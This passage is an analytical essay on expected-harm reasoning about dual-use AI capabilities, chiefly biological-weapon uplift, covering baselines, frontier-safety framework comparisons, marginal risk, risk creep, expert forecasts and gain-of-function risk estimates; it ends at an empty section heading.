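# Weighing small effects on rare catastrophes: expected-harm reasoning about dual-use AI capabilities

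## A small change in the chance of a very large harm

A dual-use capability of an AI system is one that can be used both for legitimate work and to cause serious harm. A language model that can work out why a vaccine researcher's experiment failed can do the same for someone trying to make a weapon. The idea is older than AI, and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) takes its wording from the World Health Organisation, which speaks of things "intended for benefit" that "might easily be misapplied to do harm". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some capabilities that people could misuse to develop biological weapons are also useful in medical research, so removing them would make models less useful for that research.

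People who study AI systems disagree about what to do when a capability only slightly raises the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Some hold that even a tiny rise matters when the attack could kill millions. Others say nobody can tell a rise that small from noise. The disagreement became practical in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. That does not mean the companies expected this to happen, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI systems raise the overall risk.

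### The quantities involved

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with a stated alternative, such as the internet alone. Researchers usually measure it with a controlled trial, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes, comparing a group that works with the model to one that works without it. The baseline is the probability or success rate without the AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) bases it on attackers who make little or no use of AI.

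A rise from 0.10% to 0.15% is an increase of 50% in relative terms and 0.05 percentage points in absolute terms, and the choice of measure can change which of two increases looks larger. Suppose an AI system raises a novice's chance of success at some task from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a skilled team's chance from 40% to 44%. The novice's chance triples while the team's grows by a tenth, but the team gains 4 percentage points and the novice only 0.2. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that states and groups with similar resources may gain less in relative terms because they start high, but that a modest improvement in their hands could still matter more in absolute terms.

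Expected harm is the average harm over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths has an expected harm of one death, and so does the certainty of one death. For attacks, the calculation has three factors:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a successful attempt. If attackers differ greatly, an analyst calculates the product for each kind of attacker and adds the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits risk in the same way and names the effect AI might have on each factor. "Volume uplift" means more attacks, "efficacy uplift" means a higher probability of success, and "target uplift" means the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. Because the factors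 multiply, a 10% rise in each of the three raises expected harm by 33%.

### One rise, two descriptions

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates a 0.15% chance per year that a lone attacker starts an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people. The 0.15% already combines N and P, since for events this rare the expected number of successes in a year almost equals the chance of at least one. Suppose that an AI system raises that chance by 5% in relative terms.

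| | Baseline | With the 5% rise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic in a given year | 0.15% | 0.1575% | 0.0075 percentage points |
| Expected deaths a year | 3,750 | about 3,938 | about 188 |
| Average interval between epidemics | about 667 years | about 635 years | one extra epidemic in about 13,000 years |
| Chance of at least one epidemic in 30 years | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.2 percentage points |

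(The 3,750 is the plain product of the two central values. Righetti reports a lower figure, about 2,000 deaths a year, from simulations that draw every input from a range. On that figure the 5% rise would come to about 100 deaths a year.)

The same rise therefore adds 188 expected deaths a year, or one epidemic about every 13,000 years on average. The two descriptions are equivalent, since 2.5 million deaths spread over 13,333 years is 187.5 a year. The extra deaths would number zero in almost every year and 2.5 million in about one year in 13,000, so the annual figure can mislead if it is read as a steady toll like road deaths. The long interval can also mislead, because the epidemic is as likely to come next year as in any other year.

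People who worry about dual-use capabilities point to the average of 188 deaths a year. A manufacturer whose product killed that many people every year would be held responsible, and it is hard to see why the deaths should matter less because they happen all at once. Others call the effect noise because it amounts to one extra event in 13,000 years, which is too rare to detect in any record of attacks that people alive today could compile. They can also point out that Righetti's 90% range for the baseline runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of seventy, so a 5% change in the baseline is small compared with the uncertainty about it.

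A 5% rise adds between 25 expected deaths a year, if the true baseline is at the bottom of the range, and 1,750, if it is at the top. So if the 5% figure is right, uncertainty about the baseline changes the size of the added harm but doesn't make it zero. Whether anyone has grounds for the 5% figure is a separate and harder question.

### The argument for concern

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei makes what is probably the strongest case for worry. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops and sells the kind of model at issue. He starts by observing that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that ability has been scarce. Motive and ability may even be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose,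 and such people rarely want to kill large numbers of strangers.

There have been exceptions. Amodei lists Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years; Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, and Amodei thinks this is because even they couldn't make or obtain one.

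A capable enough AI system would remove that obstacle. Amodei worries that a model could go beyond reciting facts and patiently guide a person of average ability through a process lasting weeks or months, correcting mistakes much as technical support does with a computer problem. The "disturbed loner" who has the motive would then acquire the virologist's ability, and the correlation that has protected everyone would break. The risk would grow with the number of people who have access and the years that pass, because even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once".

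In the formula, this is mostly a claim about N. Suppose that for every hundred million people able to attempt such an attack, one attempt occurs each year. If 100,000 people are able, we should expect one attempt every thousand years. If ten million are able, we should expect one every ten years, even if nobody becomes more malicious. If the newcomers include more people with a motive than the virologists did, as Amodei expects, N grows faster still. A trial that finds a small effect doesn't refute this argument, because it measures how well people do at a task, which bears on P, and not how many people would try.

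However, "sooner or later" needs a time scale. Any constant risk above zero eventually produces an attack, but at one extra epidemic in 13,000 years, the wait could be very long. Amodei is concerned with a much shorter period, with the risk "added up across millions of people and a few years of time", though he says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. His argument therefore depends on a large rise in the number of capable people, and it doesn't by itself show that a 5% rise is alarming.

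The objection Amodei rates highest is that people who could carry out a biological attack may not want to. Such an attack may well infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent individuals, and takes months of patience that most of them lack. He accepts this but calls it "very flimsy protection", because motives change and ideologically driven terrorists, such as the 9/11 hijackers, have prepared long and carefully.

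The historical record partly supports the objection. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, and that more people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. This is good evidence that trained biologists seldom turn to mass murder, but much weaker evidence about the untrained people Amodei is worried about.

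Many terrorists have been found to be fairly well educated, which seems to count against the idea that ability and motive rarely occur together. Amodei replies that if success takes a lot of ability, those who succeed will be able people, whatever the correlation between ability and motive in the wider population. That is right, but it also means that the record of successful attackers can neither confirm nor refute his view. The deciding factor is how often people who newly gained the ability would use it, which nobody has observed.

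### Biology and the contrast with cyber attack

Biology dominates this discussion mainly because h can be so large. Contagious agents spread on their own, while people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment quickly across whole populations, and Amodei expects much of the damage to come before they manage it. Righetti shows how much contagion raises expected harm. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. Reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year with agents that do not spread from person to person would take more than ten attacks a year, each killing more than a hundred people. Raising the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people, far fewer than the 2.5 million above, by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year.

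Cyberattacks differ in nearly every respect. Amodei notes that AI-led attacks have already happened, some of them large and some for state espionage. He thinks they are much less likely to kill people, and he sees some hope that defenders can keep up.

Whether a small rise stands out from the noise depends mostly on how often the events occur. Suppose a country records 10,000 serious intrusions a year. If they occur independently, chance alone moves the count by about 100 from one year to the next. A 5% rise adds 500, five times the usual variation, so an analyst could see it in a single year's figures. Engineered epidemics are so rare that the same relative rise in their probability would go undetected for millennia.

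Even with plentiful data, the count wouldn't show that AI had caused the increase, since defences and reporting habits change too. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* still relies on expert judgement to estimate the factors in the formula from a model's benchmark scores.

### What "noise" can mean

The reply that a small rise is "only noise" covers at least five different claims.

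- Nobody has detected an effect: in a laboratory trial with 153 novices by the non-profit Active Site, which Hindustan Times reports, four people with AI models completed the core tasks, against five with the internet alone.
- The probabilities are guesses, because, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges, reliable risk estimates for rare and very damaging events are lacking.
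- Other steps still block the attacker, since knowing what to do is different from getting delicate experiments to work.
- The effect may run either way, because a person who needs a model's help is badly placed to notice when its advice is wrong.
- Probabilities this small should be ignored, a view that some philosophers defend and others reject.

A person can hold one of these claims and reject the others, and some of them are in tension. If the probabilities are guesses, for instance, it is hard to be confident that they are small enough to ignore. Different evidence also bears on different claims. A better trial could overturn the claim that nobody has detected an effect, but it would not affect the position of someone who accepts the figure of one extra epidemic in 13,000 years and denies that it should influence a decision.

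## Choosing what the model is compared with

Whether an AI system's effect is small depends on which alternative we compare it with and what unit we judge. In an invented example, a novice attempting a laboratory task succeeds 2% of the time with the tools of 2021, 3% with the best AI models of 2023, 9% with a model already on the market and 10% with a new one. With the new model, the novice is five times as likely to succeed as with the tools of 2021, but the gain over the model already on the market is one percentage point, or about 11% in relative terms.

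Both statements are true. The fivefold figure measures how far AI has changed what a novice can do, while the one-point figure measures what the developer would achieve by withholding the new model, provided the older one stays available. So two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the effect is small.

### The comparisons companies use

The large developers publish frameworks that describe which capabilities call for extra safeguards, and many of these frameworks state what the model is compared with. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses a world "without generative AI", at least for cyber capabilities, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety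 Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). For help with novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) includes the comparisons used by three more companies. All six companies belong to the Forum, which is an industry body.

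| Company and subject | Comparison |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level in biology | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattack (2025 version) | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, novel biological and chemical weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Microsoft | Tools and information available now, including models anyone can download |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other companies' frontier models |
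| Amazon | Other publicly available research and existing tools |

The tools of 2021 predate ChatGPT, so a comparison with them counts the help that early chatbots gave as part of AI's effect, while a 2023 comparison treats that help as part of the starting point. A comparison with 2021 also mixes the effect of AI with other changes since then, such as any fall in the price of laboratory equipment. Comparing the model with today's world minus generative AI avoids this problem.

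Neither is easy to test. Researchers cannot give volunteers the internet of 2021, so they give them today's internet and forbid them to use AI models.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compare a model with what already exists, so the baseline moves whenever anyone releases a better one. Meta goes furthest, with a test of whether a model could "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites. Read literally, this test would let two equally dangerous models pass if each was assessed after the other came out, since neither would be unique.

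A company may also use different comparisons for different dangers. Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI names no comparison for its cyber levels. For biology, OpenAI repeats the 2021 comparison in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. This may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

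### Marginal risk

The best-developed case for comparing with what already exists comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. They define marginal risk as the extra risk that such models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. To assess it, an analyst takes six steps:

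1. Name the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given those existing risks and defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't count harm that would happen without the model. An earlier study found that open models could produce accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the same information is on the public internet, so the finding alone cannot show that the models add risk. Existing defences matter for the same reason. An email filter that catches fraudulent messages may catch them whether a person or a model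 wrote them.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" checked seven studies of misuse against its six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of them. It does not conclude that those studies were wrong, only that they could not establish an increase in risk on their own. This also helps explain why the debate had been so contentious, since researchers had worked on different steps with different assumptions and reached opposite conclusions.

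The method doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models run on an ordinary laptop, have guardrails that users can easily remove, and let people without expertise make such images of a specific person. Their judgement about cyber risk applied to the models of early 2024, and they expected the risk to change as capabilities and defences did. By August 2026, according to Free Press Journal, OpenAI had determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

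Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps provide no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit and leave out dangers that nobody has thought of. For the present question, the main gap is that the steps do not specify what a release should be compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow several comparisons, including the status quo and a more restricted release of the same model, so an analyst could follow all six steps carefully and still choose one that makes almost any release look harmless.

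### How small increases add up

Comparison with the previous model is the most likely to have that effect. If each release raises the risk by 10% over the one before, then after ten releases the risk is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times where it began. The table applies this to the 3,750 expected deaths a year from the previous section. The 10% is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured such a rise.

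| Release | Rise over previous release | Rise over starting point | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 3,750 |
| 1st | 10% | 10% | 4,125 |
| 5th | 10% | 61% | about 6,040 |
| 10th | 10% | 159% | about 9,730 |

Someone who looks only at the second column sees the same modest figure every time. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and adds that an irresponsible developer can shift the starting point for everyone by releasing a risky model.

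Each release also adds more expected deaths than the one before. The first adds 375 a year and the tenth adds about 880, though both count as a 10% rise. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that companies define their thresholds as absolute risk above a given baseline instead of relative risk. These growing increases are one reason to prefer that approach.

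A fixed starting point prevents the creep but has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. It can also seem unfair. If the limit is a 50% rise over the starting point, the fifth release crosses it, and its developer bears the whole burden of reducing a total to which four earlier releases contributed. The complaint is reasonable, but it concerns who should bear that burden and doesn't change how high the risk is.

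Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a partial remedy. When Google updates a model, it compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment of dangerous capabilities, which may be several versions back. Three updates of 10% since that assessment would therefore count as a single rise of 33% rather than three small ones. How much this helps depends on how large a rise triggers another full assessment.

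### When a rival has already released a similar model

OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if another company releases an equally capable system without comparable ones. After rigorously confirming that this has happened, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to show that they are. Google likewise treats the marginal risk of its own release as probably low if similarly capable models have few mitigations, though it lists this as one consideration among several.

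A good argument for such a clause is that if an attacker can use the rival's model, OpenAI's refusals may stop very little, yet they still deny a vaccine researcher an answer to a legitimate question. The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. It is weaker when the rival runs the model as an online service, because the rival could later withdraw or fix it.

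The argument also assumes that attackers would switch to the other model. Some would not know about it or would find it harder to use, and safeguards on the better-known product would still stop them. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival prevents companies from undercutting one another without limit. But "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective, so if every company adopted the same clause, they could all weaken their safeguards to just above the level of the weakest.

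Anthropic makes a broader version of the argument, describing safety as a collective action problem in which the overall risk depends on what several developers do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

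Anthropic is right that one company cannot keep the total low alone. However, every other developer can use the same reasoning, and each one that acts on it gives the rest more reason to do the same. The company making the judgement also profits from concluding that it should continue. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

The usual answer to a collective action problem is a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic accepts this, and thinks third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds for a similar reason. Companies' thresholds are hard to compare or audit, so a company with weak ones can claim to meet much the same commitments as its competitors, which puts pressure on them to match its thresholds.

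### One answer or everyone who asks

The second choice is whether to compare single answers or policies, and policies are the realistic unit. A model answers one person at a time, and that person is almost always harmless. But the model cannot tell most users apart, so if it answers one of them, it will answer everyone who sends the same question.

Anthropic applies this reasoning in its constitution for Claude (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The constitution says Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, would misuse the help.

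Suppose ten million people ask a question, and one in a million of them intends a mass-casualty attack. That makes ten attackers. Suppose also that the answer raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, and that a successful attack kills 10,000 people.

| Unit | Extra attacks expected | Extra deaths expected |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |
| Answers to all ten million | 0.1 | 1,000 |

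A single answer seems to carry almost no risk, but a policy of answering carries roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one additional successful attack. The two rows agree exactly, because the figures for the policy are ten million times those for a single answer. Assessing the policy as a whole adds no harm, but it prevents the mistake of rounding 0.0001 to zero ten million times. The philosopher Derek Parfit warned against ignoring small chances in this way.

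The same arithmetic applies to benefits. Answering would be worth it, in expected lives, if the answer saved more than one life for every 10,000 people who received it. For most questions, misuse would do so little damage that refusing would not be justified even if one user in ten had bad intentions. A policy can also treat users differently. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous biological questions, which preserves much of the benefit at less risk.

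Even judging one company's policy on its own can miss risk that the industry creates as a whole. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models, and all ten attackers would find any model that answered. If nine companies answer, the tenth prevents nothing by refusing. Each company can therefore correctly say that its model adds no risk given the other nine, although together the ten models account for all 1,000 expected deaths.

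If every step passes while the total risk rises, that is a sign of a badly chosen comparison or unit. A regulator who approves any release that raises the risk by less than 25% over the previous model would approve all ten releases in the earlier example. Ten more at the same rate would also pass, and the risk would then be 6.7 times where it started. The same 25% limit, applied to the original starting point, would stop the third release.

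## Estimating the baseline chance of an attack that has never happened

Terrorists have never started an epidemic, so analysts can't estimate the baseline chance by counting past cases, as they can for road deaths. Instead, they look at smaller attacks, ask experts, or break the event into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps. Their estimates can differ by a factor of millions.

### What fifty quiet years rule out

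Small groups have killed very few people with biological agents, and none has ever started an epidemic. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in Oregon, which made 751 people ill and killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental laboratory exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Few people died, but the cases are relevant to the baseline because many forecasts concern "human-caused" epidemics, which can include accidents.

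A record with no attacks still puts an upper limit on the plausible annual chance of one. If that chance is p in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this result, which statisticians call the rule of three, n quiet years exclude only rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence. Fifty quiet years therefore exclude only rates above about 6% a year.

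| Assumed chance of an epidemic each year | Chance of fifty quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99% |
| 0.15% | 93% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 6% | 5% |

The first and third rates differ by a factor of fifty, but the attack-free record is only 1.6 times as likely under the lower rate. We would need about 2,000 years without an attack to rule out Righetti's central estimate of 0.15% from the record alone.

The rule of three gives an upper limit. For a best guess, an analyst can use Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the yearly chance at 1/(n + 2) after n years without an attack, or about 1.9% after fifty years. That is nearly thirteen times Righetti's estimate, but with so little data, most of it comes from the rule's starting assumption that a yearly chance of 90% is as plausible as one of 1%.

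Both methods also assume that the chance of an attack is roughly the same every year. Hardly anyone could have built a virus from synthetic DNA in the 1970s, so those years are weak evidence of what an attacker could do now, and capable AI models existed in almost none of the fifty years. If only the last twenty years are relevant, the record rules out only annual rates above about 15%.

### Asking experts

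The best-known early survey came from Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), he sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. The result people mostly remember is a risk "as high as 50%" of an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon somewhere in the world within five years. For a major biological attack by terrorists, the average answer was 19.7% over five years and the median was 10%.

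Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not derive the 50% from the survey answers. If we take the four median answers and treat the four kinds of attack as independent, the chance of at least one is 48% over five years and 67% over ten. Lugar may have calculated his reported 50% and 70% this way, although he warned that the risks are not independent and that such a calculation is invalid. He also warned that he had not meant to run a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues find that most documents citing the survey omit that caution. Righetti's report, for example, gives the 50% simply as what experts estimated.

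None of the attacks in the survey had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote. The 2013 nerve-gas attack near Damascus doesn't count, because the survey asked about chemical attacks by terrorists and that attack is widely attributed to the Syrian government. How badly this reflects on the experts depends on which of their forecasts we test. The table shows how likely three five-year periods without an attack would have been if each forecast had been right for all three.

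| Forecast for five years | Chance of fifteen quiet years |
|---|---|
| 50%, any of the four kinds | 13% |
| 19.7%, biological (average) | 52% |
| 10%, biological (median) | 73% |

The record counts against the 50% figure, though not decisively, and is barely evidence against the biological forecasts. Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly. They calculate that the experts' average five-year answers gave roughly even odds of no attack over fifteen years, and conclude that the experts did no better than a coin flip. But at those odds, the absence of an attack was unsurprising, so it doesn't show whether the experts were right or wrong.

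The pattern of answers is more worrying than the missed forecast. About 12% of the answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with roughly 4% in the ranges on either side, which suggests that many respondents wrote "50%", perhaps because they had no idea. When Booker and colleagues reconstructed the individual answers from the published charts, the type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation. Nobody can explain the rest without the respondents' reasoning.

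A commission set up by the US Congress made a similar forecast three years later. Kellerhals (2008), in *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*, reports the commission's view that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency". This condition makes the forecast almost impossible to score, because its supporters can say the world did act.

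More recent surveys define the event better. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (LLM stands for large language model) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI systems had reached various capabilities by early 2026 or that governments and companies had taken certain precautions.

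| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both precautions | 0.4% |

The precautions were to keep AI models proprietary and safeguard them against attempts to trick them into answering, and to legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts judged that these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The superforecasters gave similar results for the capability scenarios. This agreement matters because the experts included people who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity and may have chosen the subject because it worries them.

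The 0.3% is not a baseline as used so far, because it includes whatever help from AI the respondents already expected by 2028. The estimates also seem inconsistent, since the median is lower for the scenario in which half of all non-experts could actually make influenza than for the one with a high test score, although the first should be more alarming. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but it suggests that respondents meant only that the risk would be "several times higher" and were not comparing the scenarios with each other.

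Most respondents expected AI to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio later found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the estimate should then have risen to about 1.5%. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later survey of 77 forecasters whose median for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that also included $1 trillion in damage. The panels may have differed, and some respondents may not have known about the o3 result, but it's still hard to treat 1.5% as a settled judgement of the risk once a model passed the test.

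Forecasts in the later survey varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters put the annual risk at 0.005% or less (one epidemic in 20,000 years), and a quarter put it at 1% or more (one in a century). The survey's main purpose was to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, and most forecasters expected AI to help more than it did. Virologists were furthest off and superforecasters closest. But when Parry and colleagues grouped forecasters by how accurately they had predicted the trial, they found only small differences in the outbreak forecasts. The fifteen most accurate gave a median of 0.18%, not far below the median for everyone else.

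Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers and may have moved towards them whether or not the group was right.

An earlier tournament run by the same institute in 2022 tried to improve forecasts through debate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls its forecasts the gold standard for future biological catastrophes, but acknowledges that superforecasters and specialists disagreed substantially. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or specialists, then in mixed groups. However, according to *What do XPT results tell us about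 biorisk?*, the organisers excluded the questions on catastrophic and extinction risk from pathogens from this process. They feared that written explanations might give someone dangerous ideas, so they collected those forecasts without reasons. The precaution was sensible, but it prevents outsiders from examining the arguments behind the forecasts they most need to check.

### Similar arithmetic, very different answers

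A dispute over influenza research shows that breaking an event into steps can make disagreements easier to find, and that those disagreements can be large. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, to learn whether the virus could evolve to spread between people. Critics feared that an altered virus would escape and start a pandemic.

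Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the risk in two steps, which they multiplied:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker becomes infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the dispute over such research, cites an estimate of 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The estimate puts the chance of an infection at about 0.2% per laboratory-year, based on the accident record of American high-security laboratories. It puts the chance that an infection would spread at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and roughly 0.1% per laboratory-year. The estimate assumes a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. The lower figure of 2,000 expected deaths combines the smallest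 pandemic with the higher probability, and using the lower probability would reduce it to 200.

Fouchier used the same data but estimated one pandemic in 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. He argued that the general accident record did not apply to his laboratory. *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) lists the laboratory's precautions: trained staff handled animals in pairs, all experiments took place inside closed cabinets and isolators, and everyone wore protective masks and was vaccinated against the strain.

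The two sides differ in how much they assume those precautions reduce the chance of an infection that spreads. The precautions would have to cut the risk by a factor of more than three million to bring it from one in 10,000 to one in 33 billion. Six or seven barriers could do this if each stopped nine-tenths of the accidents that got past the others. But barriers often fail together. An exhausted worker may tear a glove and forget to report it, and a flaw in the building's design can defeat several protections at once.

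American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens reported no accidental viral infections between 2004 and 2010, which might seem to favour Fouchier. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, answered with the rule of three, under which zero infections are compatible with any rate up to 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. With 2,000 laboratory-years, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% they had used. They added that accidental infections had occurred at high-security laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that under-reporting is common everywhere.

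Fouchier was right that a careful laboratory is safer than an average one, but no safety record could support a figure like his. Thirty years without an accident would show only that a laboratory's yearly accident rate is below about 10%. A moratorium would also cover every laboratory doing such work, including less careful ones. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports fourteen such laboratories in 2017. If Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate applied to all fourteen, their combined rate would be between 0.14% and 1.4% a year.

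A third estimate falls between the two. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in this kind of research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) doubles this range to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious as accidents, and multiplies it by four to include the rest of the world. The result, 0.016% to 0.8% a year, contains the 0.3% from the surveys. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the definitions differ, and a range this wide would contain many guesses.

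### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A figure such as one in 33 billion years tells us what follows if the argument behind it is sound. In "Probing the Improbable" (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out how to allow for the chance that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, meaning it contains no serious mistake in theory, model or arithmetic. P(X | A) is the risk the analyst calculated. The second term is the risk if the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance that it is unsound.

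Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's reasoning has a serious flaw, and that in that case the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure of one in 10,000 a year. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in ten million a year, about 3,300 times the risk Fouchier calculated. The total is therefore also about one in ten million, and it would hardly change if another precaution cut the calculated risk to one in 300 billion years. The only way to lower it much is to become more confident that the argument is right, or that the risk would be low even if it were wrong.

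Errors can make a risk look too high or too low. But when the calculated risk is one in 33 billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower, so doubts about the calculation push the estimate up. The effect is modest for larger risks. If Righetti's 0.15% had a one-in-ten chance of resting on a bad model, and the risk in that case were 0.5%, the corrected figure would be 0.185%.

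The formula requires a value for the risk if the argument fails but gives no way to estimate it. Someone determined to be alarmed could choose a high value and make almost any activity look dangerous. The formula is most useful against false reassurance, when people see a tiny calculated number and don't ask how the analyst reached it.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

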